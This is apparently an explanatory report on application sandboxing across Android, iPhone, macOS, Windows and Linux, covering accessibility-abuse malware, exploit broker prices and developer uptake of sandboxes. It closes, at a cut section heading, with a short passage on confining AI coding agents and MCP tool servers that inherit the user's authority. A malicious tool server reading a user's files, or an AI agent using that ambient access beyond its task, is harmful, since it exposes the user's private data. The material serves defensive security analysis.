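The sandbox doesn't prevent this because the editor never tries to open the bank's database, an attempt the kernel would still block. Android passes the text on the screen to the editor. The bank's app then sends the payment under its own user ID, which makes the app a confused deputy. User IDs and SELinux control which process may open a file or contact a service, but they can't check whether a tap reflects what the phone's owner wants.

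Removing accessibility services would stop the attack but also take away tools that many disabled people depend on. Apple doesn't let outside developers offer a service that can read and operate other apps on an iPhone. This prevents the attack but leaves iPhone users dependent on the assistive features Apple builds.

Google has made it harder for apps from outside a store to get accessibility access. Since Android 13, if someone installs an app through a browser or a messaging app, Android blocks the switch for the app's accessibility service. To turn it on, the owner has to find the app's information page, allow restricted settings and then go back to the switch.

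At first, the restriction didn't cover apps installed by the method that app stores use, because Google didn't want to break other stores. Malware developers responded with harmless-looking apps that used the same method to install malicious ones. Google later extended the restriction to more permissions. In 2025 it announced that Android 16 would stop people from granting accessibility access during phone calls, which addresses swindlers who talk their victims through the settings.

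Banks can also partly protect themselves. Since Android 14, developers can hide sensitive parts of the screen from services that aren't declared as accessibility tools. How well this works depends on someone checking that the declarations are true.

Most of these measures make a bad decision slower and harder, but the owner can still make it. They also depend on where an app came from. If accessibility abuse declines after such a change, the credit should go mainly to the control of app sources, since the sandbox will not have changed.

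Malicious apps are still a problem on Android. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian government report on Russian hackers who used malicious apps and exploits to spy on soldiers and officials and steal money from them. iVerify describes a large supply of cheap, ready-made spyware kits for Android. These accounts establish that such attacks happen, but they don't separate apps that abuse accessibility features from those that use exploits or ordinary permissions.

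### Malware that comes with the phone or through the store

Some Android phones have malware before their owners install anything. According to Cybernews' *Preinstalled Android malware detections more than double in a year*, Kaspersky found that the monthly number of affected devices more than doubled between November 2025 and October 2026. The devices included televisions and children's watches as well as phones. Two malware families, Triada and Keenadu, accounted for 88 percent of the preinstalled infections Kaspersky identified in the first ten months of 2026.

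Triada runs with system privileges and can insert its code into other apps. It needs no exploit chain or accessibility service because a manufacturer or supplier has already built it into the system. Checking the finished software and controlling manufacturing more tightly would each help more than a stricter sandbox.

The App Store has failed to catch spyware too. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that spyware posing as a support app targeted Italian iPhone users for six months before Apple removed it. App review failed here, but the sandbox failed only if the app took data that its users hadn't given it and that Apple's rules should have protected.

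### Stealing the same data from a computer

Desktop information stealers, such as RedLine and Lumma on Windows, are programs that quickly copy valuable data and send it to a criminal. They look for saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and browser cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. A criminal can sometimes use a stolen cookie to enter an account without its password.

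GHOSTBLADE looked for much the same things on iPhones, but the work needed to reach them was very different:

| Attack | Flaws it needs to exploit | What the victim does | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSword on an iPhone | Five | Opens a web page on an outdated phone | Files and passwords from across the phone |
| Accessibility malware on Android | None | Installs an app and switches on its service | What other apps show on the screen |
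| Information stealer on a traditional desktop | None | Runs a program | All the files the user can read |

On a traditional desktop, the photo editor could be an information stealer. Once someone runs it, it has the user's ambient authority, so it can open the browser's files. Browsers usually encrypt saved passwords, but the browser must be able to decrypt them, and other programs running as the same user can often get the key the same way.

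The stealer still has to get onto the computer, often by posing as a free program or a cracked game. Android banking malware also depends on deception, but the phone's owner has to make at least one further decision. Because the malware can't copy the bank app's files, it also has to wait for the app to show something useful.

An exploit kit removes this advantage for anyone with a vulnerable phone. Opening a page that contains DarkSword is easier than installing a program, and the attacker may get more than a desktop stealer would. DarkSword stops working once Apple fixes the flaws it exploits, but a stealer on a traditional desktop doesn't rely on a flaw that an update could fix.

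## What exploit prices show about sandbox strength

Attackers who can't find the flaws needed for an exploit chain like DarkSword's can sometimes buy them, and several buyers advertise what they will pay. If a sandbox makes attacks harder, working exploits should cost more. But prices also depend on who wants an exploit, how many people are selling one and how soon an update will make it useless.

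### Two kinds of buyer

Exploit brokers deal in zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Paganini (2024), in *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, explains that brokers resell exploits for these flaws to intelligence agencies, law enforcement and government contractors. These customers want the flaw to stay unfixed, so they often pay for the seller's silence as well as the exploit. Tsyrklevich (2015), who studied leaked deals by the spyware company Hacking Team, found that buyers typically pay only after receiving and testing an exploit, so the seller has to trust them to pay. Buyers also have to trust the seller not to sell the exploit again.

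Software makers buy for the opposite reason, to fix the flaws. Apple and Google run bounty programs that pay researchers to report them. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest sponsored by the security company Trend Micro, gives prizes for demonstrating working exploits. Software makers have generally paid less than brokers for similar flaws.

### A decade of offers

The broker Zerodium published its first price list in late 2015, which SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits* describes. Fortune (2016) reported its next big increase, and Security Affairs and SecurityWeek covered its two lists from 2019. Crowdfense's 2019 offers appear in Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* and, for computers, in SecurityWeek. Google's latest figures come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Each amount below is the most the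 buyer offered:

| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Computer or browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 for Chrome |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 | — |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | Case by case | $1 million for Windows |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million for Chrome on Windows |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | — |
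| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $2–3 million for Chrome |
| November 2025 | Apple | $2 million | — | $100,000 for bypassing Gatekeeper on a Mac |
| Spring 2026 | Google | — | $1.5 million for a Pixel's security chip | $250,000 for Chrome |

From 2019 onward, the highest iPhone offers are for zero-click chains, which work without any action by the phone's owner. The computer offers aren't exact equivalents. For example, a Chrome chain on a computer also has to escape Chrome's own sandbox.

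Paganini attributes the rise in Crowdfense's offers to better security. That is plausible, but the iPhone already had a sandbox in 2015, so the addition of one doesn't explain the increase since then. The increase may partly reflect tighter sandbox rules, along with other defenses and greater demand. Crowdfense's offer for Chrome also rose between 2019 and 2024, which suggests some of the causes weren't specific to phones.

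An older price list shows that a sandbox doesn't guarantee a high exploit price. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) cites 2012 prices of $30,000 to $60,000 for Android exploits and $60,000 to $120,000 for Windows exploits. The Windows exploits cost twice as much even though Android sandboxed its apps and ordinary Windows programs ran without a sandbox. According to the paper, such lists may miss the most valuable sales, which tend to happen in private.

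Contest prizes are smaller, but they are actually paid. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, researchers earned $1.29 million for 47 zero-days, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). That is an average of about $27,000 per zero-day. The targets included AI coding tools and databases, so the average is weak evidence of what phone exploits are worth.

### What an escape adds to the price

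Apple offers separate rewards for how far an attack gets after someone opens a malicious page in Safari:

```
run code in the web page's process:   $10,000
also escape that process's sandbox:   $300,000
also take control of the kernel:      $1,000,000

added by the escape:   $300,000 - $10,000 = $290,000
```

By this calculation, the escape accounts for 97 percent of the $300,000 reward. Zerodium's 2015 list allows the same subtraction, with smaller results:

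| List | Code execution alone | With a sandbox escape | Added by the escape | Escape's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, Safari | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | 40% |
| Zerodium, Chrome | $30,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | 63% |
| Apple, Safari | $10,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 | 97% |

Part of the difference between 2015 and now may reflect a stronger sandbox, since Apple reports that it has cut the web process off from thousands of connections to other processes. But Apple also pays less for exploits that stay inside the sandbox because it wants researchers to build complete chains, so its $10,000 reward is a poor estimate of the price of code execution. Crowdfense offered $200,000 for code execution in 2024.

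Crowdfense's price list shows another problem with subtracting one price from another. The company offered $200,000 for running code in Chrome and $200,000 for escaping Chrome's sandbox, or $400,000 for both. It offered $2 million to $3 million for a chain that ran code and gained higher privileges on the device. The list has no separate price for gaining those privileges, which must explain some of the gap. The rest may be a premium for parts that work together reliably. An escape may also be worth far more to a buyer who already has every other part of a chain.

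These estimates concern the browser's sandbox, which is stricter than an ordinary app's. The photo editor's case requires no subtraction, because its developer's code already runs on the phone. Apple offers up to $100,000 for showing that a malicious iPhone app can access sensitive user data, and up to $500,000 if the app gains control of the kernel. It pays $5,000 for a sandbox escape that works only on a Mac.

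Apple sets its rewards to direct researchers toward the attacks it worries about most, so the 20-fold gap between the iPhone and Mac rewards doesn't show that the iPhone's sandbox is 20 times as strong. Particle News reports that Apple had halved the Mac reward from $10,000, and nothing suggests that the Mac's sandbox had become half as strong. In late 2025, Apple also raised the reward for going from an app to the kernel from $150,000 to $500,000, while the reward for reaching sensitive data stayed at $100,000.

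Google's rewards for Chrome bugs come closer to isolating the sandbox's effect on price. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Now Offering Up to $250,000 for Chrome Vulnerabilities*, the highest payouts go to memory corruption bugs in unsandboxed processes. The same type of bug lets an attacker do more when the process has no sandbox. The rewards still reflect Google's judgment of the sandbox's value and don't measure the extra work an escape takes.

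### When Android overtook the iPhone

In 2015, Zerodium offered five times as much for an iPhone exploit as for an Android one, though its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said attacking iOS cost ten times more. A year later the ratio was 7.5 to 1, and Bekrar said iOS exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve. In September 2019, Zerodium offered 25 percent more for an Android exploit than for an iPhone one. If prices measured only difficulty, Android would have gone from being much easier to attack than the iPhone to being harder to attack in three years.

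Security Affairs quotes Bekrar himself giving that explanation. He said that Android's security was improving with every release and that full exploit chains had become very hard to develop. Google had been tightening SELinux's rules for years.

However, the price list changed in ways that better Android security can't explain. Zerodium cut its offer for an iPhone chain that needed one click from $1.5 million to $1 million, and Tech Monitor reports that the company blamed a "flood" of iOS exploits. Its offer for a zero-click iPhone chain stayed at $2 million. A larger supply of exploits is a better explanation for the cut than a weaker sandbox. The supply might still be evidence about security, because exploits are more likely to become plentiful when enough researchers can find them.

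The timing suggests other influences on the prices. PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* notes that the new prices followed the exposure of a large campaign that had attacked iPhone users through malicious websites. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) names the release of Android 10 as another likely cause, since a new version can break old exploits and create demand for replacements.

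The size of the change is also uncertain. Goodin (2019) notes that Zerodium's previous list had no comparable Android price, because the company negotiated those purchases case by case. Crowdfense's 2019 list had the same maximum price for both systems. Zerodium may therefore have been catching up with a rival, as CyberScoop's *Zerodium offers $2.5 million for Android zero-days, in keeping with market rates* implies.

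### Supply, demand and shelf life

VMware's ESXi keeps virtual machines apart on a server. In March 2019, the exploit buyer Zerodium raised its offer for an escape from ESXi to $500,000, up from $80,000 in August 2017. The price rose even though Zerodium's Bekrar thought ESXi probably had many critical vulnerabilities. He said government customers needed exploits for it (Paganini, 2019, *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*).

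SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus* reports that Zerodium once stopped buying iOS sandbox escapes for two to three months because it had received too many exploits. An escape that Zerodium refused to buy could still have let an attacker out of the sandbox.

Faster updates can also raise or lower exploit prices without any change to the sandbox. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits and increased brokers' risks. A buyer may pay less for an exploit that could stop working next month, but may also need to replace it sooner.

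Exclusivity can affect the price just as much. In April 2026, a seller on the dark web asked $17,000 for exclusive rights to a supposed iOS exploit chain, or $900 to $3,000 for a non-exclusive copy. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) lists the seller's claims, which include a sandbox escape and password theft. Brokers offer millions for a chain like that, so the seller was probably lying or selling something much weaker.

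### Offers and payments

Advertised maximum payouts don't show what researchers usually receive. Apple says it has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. Several reports earned $500,000. Tsai complains in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* that Apple has moved exploits into lower-paying categories and withheld payments until the press got involved.

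Google's largest payment for an Android exploit by August 2024 was $605,000, to a researcher who had chained five vulnerabilities, according to Газета.Ru's *$10 млн — не предел. В «Лаборатории Касперского» составили список самых дорогих уязвимостей* (2024). That payment was about a quarter of Zerodium's advertised maximum for Android, although the two amounts might not be for exploits that do the same things.

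Broker lists can also understate prices. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered $20 million for phone exploits when the highest price on Zerodium's list was still $2.5 million. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive told TechCrunch that competitors probably paid more than they advertised and hadn't updated their lists. If so, an increase on a public list may come years after the real price rose.

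*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) is similarly cautious about the price lists, calling them "imperfect market windows" that show only the order of magnitude. It argues that buyers pay for a working capability, such as taking over a phone without a click, rather than for a bug as such. A high price for an exploit chain therefore covers reliability, secrecy and support for different phone models as well as the sandbox escape.

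### Cheaper bugs, expensive chains

AI systems have made individual bugs much easier to find. AI Central reports that one company's agent found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, for about $1,000 of computing. In spring 2026, Google cut its basic reward for a memory safety bug in Chrome to $500, and some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their previous level. But it kept its reward for a full Chrome exploit chain at $250,000 and raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million.

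Apple kept its top reward at $2 million but limited how many open reports a researcher could have, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that changes to its products make full exploit chains increasingly difficult.

This would be expected if sandboxes and other barriers keep a single bug from being enough. But both companies were also trying to discourage large numbers of poor reports, and lower rewards for simple bugs help with that whether or not exploit chains have become harder to build.

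Criminals' prices for exploits didn't fall noticeably either. The security company Bi.Zone found them stable in 2026, with zero-days for business equipment starting at $50,000, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Bi.Zone thought this was because AI tools couldn't yet write a complete working exploit. That looks doubtful, because Google had documented an AI-generated zero-day exploit in a real attack that May.

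### What attackers pay, and what malware needs

A sustained rise in offers from several buyers is reasonable evidence that a new, exclusive exploit chain for phones has become more expensive to obtain. Crowdfense's increase in its offers from $3 million to at least $5 million supports this for both iPhones and Android. The sandbox probably contributes, because reports of real attacks show developers using extra flaws to escape it, but we can't tell from the prices how much of the increase it caused.

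Most criminals don't buy exploits in this market. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found that most prices on the underground forums it studied were below $2,000, and none were above $8,000. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 32 percent of the zero-day advertisements Bi.Zone counted from January to October 2026 were for Microsoft products and 15 percent were for WordPress, the website software. Criminals don't need any of these exploits if they can persuade the user of a photo editor to turn on an accessibility service.

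A criminal who does need an exploit may not have to pay to develop it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, concluded that renting exploits out as a service could drastically cut development costs, because many attackers share them. When Apple raised its rewards in late 2025, it said that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from spyware that cost millions to develop and targeted very few people. But by the end of that year, Coruna had reached ordinary criminals.

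## Desktop attempts to add app sandboxing

Malware on a computer seldom needs an exploit chain like DarkSword, because most desktop programs still run without a sandbox. macOS, Windows and Linux all have application sandboxes, and Apple's Mac sandbox is older than the iPhone's App Store. But desktop developers can usually choose not to sandbox their programs.

### Apple's sandbox on the Mac

Apple introduced its sandbox, then called Seatbelt, with Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007. A program had to ask to be confined, which Levin (2016), in *Hack in the (sand)Box*, likens to wanting to go to jail. Few outside developers used it. Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019), in *State of the Sandbox*, explain that the early version was easy to bypass, that its rules were written in an undocumented language, and that Apple applied it almost exclusively to its own system processes.

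In 2011, Mac OS X 10.7 added the App Sandbox, a simpler version for outside developers. A developer turns it on with an entitlement, and the app then gets a private directory and loses access to the user's other files, the camera and the microphone. The developer can regain specific abilities for the app by choosing from about 50 more entitlements. One of them lets the app open files that the user selects in a system picker, which is most of the access a legitimate photo editor needs.

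The developer of a malicious photo editor can leave out the sandbox entitlement, and the app will run with its user's full authority. An optional sandbox therefore mainly protects people from honest developers' mistakes, such as a bug that lets a malicious picture take over the editor. Blochberger and colleagues point out that Apple's documentation excludes deliberately malicious software from the threats the App Sandbox is supposed to handle.

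Since June 1, 2012, Apple has required new apps in the Mac App Store to use the sandbox, but developers can still offer Mac software without it on their own websites. Some developers left the store over the rule. Panic, for example, withdrew its web editor Coda in 2014 after struggling to make its features work in the sandbox.

### What developers do when they can choose

Blochberger and colleagues measured how much the store's rule mattered. Between November 2017 and September 2018, they downloaded every free app they could find in the German Mac App Store, about a quarter of all the store's apps. They also collected apps from MacUpdate, a download site that doesn't require sandboxing. MacUpdate listed 37,238 apps, but many links were dead and many apps were too old to run, so the sample from that site was 4,672 apps.

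An app can contain the sandbox entitlement and still run without a sandbox, so the researchers started each app, waited about 30 seconds and asked macOS whether the process was confined:

| Source | Apps tested | Sandboxed | Not sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 8,366 | 7,825 (93.5%) | 541 (6.5%) |
| MacUpdate | 4,672 | 511 (10.9%) | 4,161 (89.1%) |

Almost all of the unsandboxed store apps dated from before the rule, and Apple seems to have let their developers keep updating them.

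The two sources might attract different kinds of software, so the 173 apps that appeared in both offer a better comparison. The store version was sandboxed in 147 cases, and in 94 of those (64 percent) the MacUpdate version wasn't. These developers had already made a version that worked in the sandbox and still offered one without it. Some MacUpdate copies may have been outdated, and others may have had features the sandbox would have blocked. Even so, this is good evidence that apps were sandboxed more because the store required it than because developers preferred it.

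The study counted apps rather than users, so a rarely used utility had the same weight as a popular browser. It is also eight years old and includes no data on how many Macs were infected.

Developers who did use the sandbox mostly asked for modest access. The percentages here are shares of the sandboxed apps from each source:

| What the entitlement allows | Mac App Store | MacUpdate |
|---|---|---|
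| Connecting to the network | 65% | 76% |
| Reading and changing files the user selects | 43% | 81% |
| Keeping access to selected files after a restart | 9% | 31% |
| Reading and changing the Downloads folder | 5% | 7% |
| Using the microphone | 5% | 5% |

The picker was far more common than standing access to any of the user's folders. Requests also tended to fit an app's purpose. Nearly 60 percent of weather apps could ask for the user's location, while games had the fewest entitlements. The researchers manually examined the apps with the most entitlements or with unique combinations and found nothing suspicious, though they didn't test whether apps used everything they had requested. Over time, developers added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed.

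These choices look sensible partly because the table includes only programs whose developers chose to sandbox them. A developer whose program needed access to the whole disk would probably not have used the sandbox.

Some of the sandboxed apps on MacUpdate also had a way around their own limits. To keep risky work away from valuable data, macOS lets developers move part of an app's work to a helper, a separate process with its own sandbox. In the store, 46 of the 64 apps with helpers had at least one helper with fewer privileges than the app. On MacUpdate, 95 of 110 had at least one helper with more privileges than the app, and nearly all of those helpers had no sandbox. An attacker who took over such an app might be able to get the helper to open files that the app couldn't.

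Six Mac App Store apps had the sandbox entitlement but ran without the sandbox. Their entitlement lists began with an invisible marker that some text editors add to files. Apple's code couldn't read a list that began this way, so macOS didn't apply the sandbox. The developers probably added the marker by accident, but anyone could have added it on purpose and still passed Apple's review. Apple fixed the bug in macOS 10.13.5.

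Blochberger and colleagues blame the design of the Mac sandbox for this bug. Every Mac app starts without a sandbox, and system code running inside the app's own process has to turn it on before the developer's code begins. On an iPhone, the kernel enforces the sandbox and would have stopped an app that had no container.

### Privacy prompts for unsandboxed Mac apps

Apple has since limited unsandboxed programs mostly through prompts. macOS Mojave, released in 2018, required even unsandboxed apps to get the user's consent before accessing certain private data. A year later, macOS Catalina extended this requirement to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

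So the malicious photo editor can no longer read the tax returns in the Documents folder without asking. But it has a believable reason to ask, and one approval gives it access to the whole folder. It can still read many other files in the user's home directory without a prompt, including the hidden files where programmers often keep keys to their servers.

Mojave also introduced notarization, in which Apple scans apps from outside the store for known malware. To qualify, an app must use the "hardened runtime", which restricts things like loading another developer's code. Blochberger and colleagues expected this to drastically change the results for apps outside the store. But notarization doesn't require the App Sandbox, so a notarized photo editor can still lack a private directory. If Mac infections have fallen since then, malware scanning could be the reason.

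### AppContainer and the apps that stayed outside it

Windows Vista gave every process and file an integrity level. Most files have medium integrity, so a low-integrity process can't change them but can usually still read them. A low-integrity photo editor, for example, could steal a user's tax returns even though it couldn't encrypt them.

AppContainer, introduced with Windows 8 in 2012, also limits what an app can read. A process in an AppContainer runs at the low integrity level, and when it tries to open something, Windows checks the app's permissions as well as the user's. According to Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation*, the company recognizes AppContainer as a security boundary, a status it never gave to User Account Control.

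Microsoft at first reserved AppContainer for a new kind of app, later called Universal Windows Platform (UWP) apps, which it distributed through its store. As on phones, developers declared the abilities their app needed, and users gave permission for the camera, microphone and location. But developers had to write UWP apps for new programming interfaces, while traditional Windows (Win32) programs kept working with full access. Microsoft later allowed Win32 programs into its store without requiring AppContainer. Privacy Guides' *Windows is Testing New Privacy Protections For Apps* (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer actively develops UWP.

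In 2023, Microsoft tried to bring AppContainer to the older programs with a feature called Win32 app isolation. The developer of an honest photo editor would use it like this:

1. Run the editor in a learning mode, which allows each action but logs those that isolation would have blocked.
2. Choose which of the logged abilities the editor needs, such as access to the printer.
3. Declare those abilities and repackage the editor.

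The log includes only what the editor did during testing. If nobody tried to import pictures from an old scanner, that feature may fail for customers who use one. Microsoft says most programs need few or no code changes, but the developer still has to test, repackage and support the isolated version.

The package runs isolated only on supported versions of Windows and falls back to full trust on others, according to Microsoft's *App isolation release notes*. Sanfilippo (2023) noted in *Win32 App Isolation* that the feature protects against unintended breaches but not against rogue apps, because developers have to opt in. The Mac's App Sandbox has the same weakness outside the Mac App Store.

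Microsoft says Win32 app isolation is designed to be the default on Windows clients. In August 2026, Privacy Guides wrote that it had long been stuck in preview and had last been updated in 2024.

### Microsoft's plans in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a broader change in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*. Windows would prompt users "just like on your smartphone" when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. It would also allow only properly signed programs to run by default, though users and administrators could make exceptions.

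The new prompts are a change of approach for Microsoft. When it launched Win32 app isolation, its *Public preview improve Win32 app security via app isolation* (2023) called it critical not to leave security decisions to users through "cryptic security prompts". The new prompts are supposed to be clearer, but the Android studies suggest that clarity alone won't be enough. Much will depend on whether Windows asks for access to one file, one folder or everything, which the announcement doesn't specify.

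Signing probably won't add much against unwanted programs, because many of those on Windows already had valid signatures, as Kotzias and colleagues found.

By November 2026, Microsoft had delivered only parts of the plan, and only in test versions. A beta released in October lets users control camera, microphone and location access separately for each desktop program. Huculak (2026) explains in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade, but Microsoft rolls back new* that traditional programs previously shared one setting for the whole device. Programs that already had access keep it. Huculak doesn't mention a similar control for files, which are the main target of information-stealing malware.

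Another part, Baseline Protection, checks whether a PC has eight existing protections switched on, such as Secure Boot, which blocks malicious software during startup. Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a general release in 2027. Apps can read the result and refuse to run on a PC that fails, which could help a bank or an online exam service. None of the eight checks stops one app from accessing another app's files.

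Microsoft's most ambitious new isolation work is for AI agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes an early preview that lets developers restrict which files and network addresses an agent can reach.

### Flatpak and Snap on Linux

Linux users traditionally install programs from collections that volunteers or companies maintain for each version of Linux. Those programs can do anything the user can. Flatpak and Snap, two newer ways to package programs, add a sandbox.

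Flatpak gives each program its own view of the system, which leaves out most of the user's files. To open a picture, a photo editor can call a portal, a service outside the sandbox that shows a file chooser and passes back only the picture the user selects. This works like a phone's system picker.

But the person who packages a program can also request standing permissions, including access to the whole home directory. A photo editor with that permission can read the user's tax returns without showing a prompt. It can often escape the sandbox too, by adding a command to the file that sets up the user's terminal. The command then runs with the user's full authority the next time a terminal opens. Packagers often request broad access because older programs open files by name instead of calling a portal.

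Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, makes Snap, which combines a similar private view with seccomp and AppArmor, a mandatory access control system like SELinux. Programs that can't work within these limits can use "classic" confinement, which, despite its name, has no sandbox and lets a program do whatever its user can do. Canonical reviews requests for classic confinement, and this review is the main protection against harmful classic snaps.

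The number of Flatpaks and snaps on a computer is a poor measure of how many programs are confined, because some may have access only to selected files while others can rewrite any file the user owns.

### A code editor in the sandbox

A code editor shows why some programs resist confinement even when their developers are willing. Suppose a programmer opens a project folder through a system picker, and the editor gets access to that folder alone. A normal day's work soon requires more:

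| What the programmer does | What the editor needs beyond the project folder |
|---|---|
| Edits a file | Nothing |
| Compiles the project | A compiler and libraries that other projects also use |
| Adds a library | Network access and a shared download folder |
| Runs the tests | Permission to run newly written code |
| Uploads the changes | The programmer's key or password for the server |
| Installs a plug-in | Permission to run another developer's code inside the editor |

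The editor's maker can't list these needs in advance, because each programmer uses different tools. Asking for permission each time produces so many prompts that people learn to approve them, while asking once for everything means the sandbox provides very little protection. Microsoft publishes its editor, Visual Studio Code, as a classic snap, which avoids the problem because it has no sandbox.

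If a downloaded project is malicious, its build script can read the programmer's server key and send it to a stranger, because the script runs with the same authority as the code editor. A photo editor would never need that key, and a file picker can give it one picture at a time without disrupting the user's work.

Another option is to put the project, the compiler and the libraries together in a virtual machine or container. The tools then have full access to each other but can't reach the programmer's photographs or mail. This means installing and updating a second set of tools, and the server key still needs careful handling, but nobody has to predict every file the compiler might open.

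### Why most programs stayed outside

Most programs don't run compilers, so the code editor's problems with sandboxing can't explain why 89 percent of the MacUpdate apps had no sandbox. Many of those apps, like the photo editor, could have worked with a file picker.

Part of the reason is that developers wrote desktop programs for decades assuming the programs could open any file the user could. A photo editor might look for recent pictures by name, load fonts from a shared folder and keep its settings next to the user's documents, all of which fail in a sandbox. Google faced the same difficulty with scoped storage on Android, but it could eventually require the change through new Android versions and Google Play rules. Apple has that power over new apps in the Mac App Store but much less over apps distributed elsewhere.

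Desktop programs also run inside one another and control one another. A plug-in runs one developer's code in another developer's program, and a script can make the mail program send pictures that the photo editor has just resized. Sandboxing blocks both unless someone designs an exception. Among the sandboxed Mac apps, 3.2 percent had permission to control other apps, the most common temporary exception to Apple's rules. The true demand is probably higher, since developers whose apps relied heavily on automation had good reason to avoid the sandbox.

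The incentives may matter most. A developer who confines an app has to do the work, answer complaints about missing features and perhaps lose customers to a rival that kept those features. Users get the benefit but can hardly see it. On the Mac, the only easy way to tell whether an app was sandboxed was a column in Activity Monitor that Apple hides by default. Windows recently added a similar optional column to Task Manager, which Brink describes in *See Which Apps are Running in an AppContainer in Windows 11*. Blochberger and colleagues found that an app's entitlements had no apparent effect on its ratings in the store, where users can't see them. A developer therefore has little chance of being rewarded for requesting fewer entitlements.

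The 94 apps with a sandboxed version in the store and an unsandboxed one elsewhere fit this explanation well. Technical difficulty can't be the whole reason for the unsandboxed versions, because sandboxed ones already existed.

### Browsers, Chromebooks and iPads

If these are the right causes, sandboxes should succeed on desktop-like machines where the causes are absent. Web browsers are the clearest example. When Chrome launched in 2008, it ran web pages in restricted processes, and other major browsers later adopted similar designs. On Windows, Chrome restricts these processes with integrity levels and AppContainer, tools that most ordinary programs don't use.

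Websites had never been able to open a visitor's files freely, so sandboxing them broke very little. A site that wants a photo has to show a file chooser, and the visitor selects what to upload. Each browser maker also had to build only one sandbox to cover every website, and had a direct interest in doing so because people blame the browser when a page infects their computer. Plug-ins such as Flash were harder to sandbox because they ran other companies' code with more access than a page had. Browser makers first tried to confine them and eventually removed them.

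This sandbox protects the computer from a web page but doesn't protect the browser from other programs, so an information stealer can still copy the browser's cookies.

Google built ChromeOS, the system on Chromebooks, around the browser. The first Chromebooks in 2011 ran only web apps, so Google had no old programs to support. When it later added Linux programs for developers, it put them in a virtual machine. A code editor and its compilers can work freely there, but they can open the user's other files only if the user shares the folder containing them.

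iPads run apps in the same kind of sandbox as iPhones, and many people use them for photo editing, office documents and drawing. This weakens the argument that serious work requires ambient authority. Programming is the revealing exception. An iPad code editor can't start a compiler that another developer supplied, so programmers often use the iPad to connect to a computer somewhere else.

All three successes began with compulsory rules and little or no old software, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered more. The Mac App Store helps a little to separate them, because it had compulsory rules but plenty of old software, and 93.5 percent of its free apps were sandboxed. But developers who couldn't or wouldn't comply could leave the store, which made that figure easier to reach.

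### The case for an open desktop

Defenders of desktop systems think much of this freedom is worth the drawbacks. In its February announcement, Microsoft credited Windows's success to the "freedom to install any app and openness to every developer". An open system lets people build tools that its maker didn't anticipate or wouldn't approve. Backup programs, debuggers, screen readers and security scanners need to look inside other programs or their files. On a phone, such tools can work only as far as Apple or Google allows.

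Blochberger and colleagues favor sandboxing but share part of this concern. They warn that forcing developers to use it might be effective but would limit their freedom to build apps with sophisticated features. A company that sets the rules for every program can also use them to hold back a competitor, not just to protect users.

A system can sandbox programs and still let users install any program they want. Android, for example, runs an app from a website in the same sandbox as one from Google Play. It is harder to settle what a program may do once it is installed, but a default sandbox with exceptions seems a reasonable compromise. A photo editor would start with access to its own private directory and the files the user picks, while a backup program would ask for access to the whole disk.

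The exceptions would still need protection from abuse, since a malicious photo editor could ask its user to turn off the sandbox, much as Android malware asks for accessibility access. Windows already offers one alternative for untrusted software, Windows Sandbox, which opens a temporary desktop in a virtual machine and deletes its contents when the user closes it. That works for trying out a suspicious program, but not for a photo editor whose user wants to keep pictures there between sessions.

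## Sandboxes in AI agent runtimes

A coding agent is as hard to confine as a code editor, and it starts with the same ambient authority. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs with a real user's permissions by default.

An agent runtime is the software that carries out an agent's actions. When the language model outputs a command, the runtime starts it as an ordinary process under the user's account. Unless the runtime adds a sandbox, the command can open any file the user can open.

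Agents also use tool servers, separate programs that offer functions such as looking up the weather or searching a database. The most common standard for connecting them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and inherit the agent's authority. MCP defines the messages between agent and server but doesn't limit what the server can reach. A malicious weather server can therefore read the user's tax returns, as the photo editor could on a PC in 2007.

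### What Codex and Claude Code restrict

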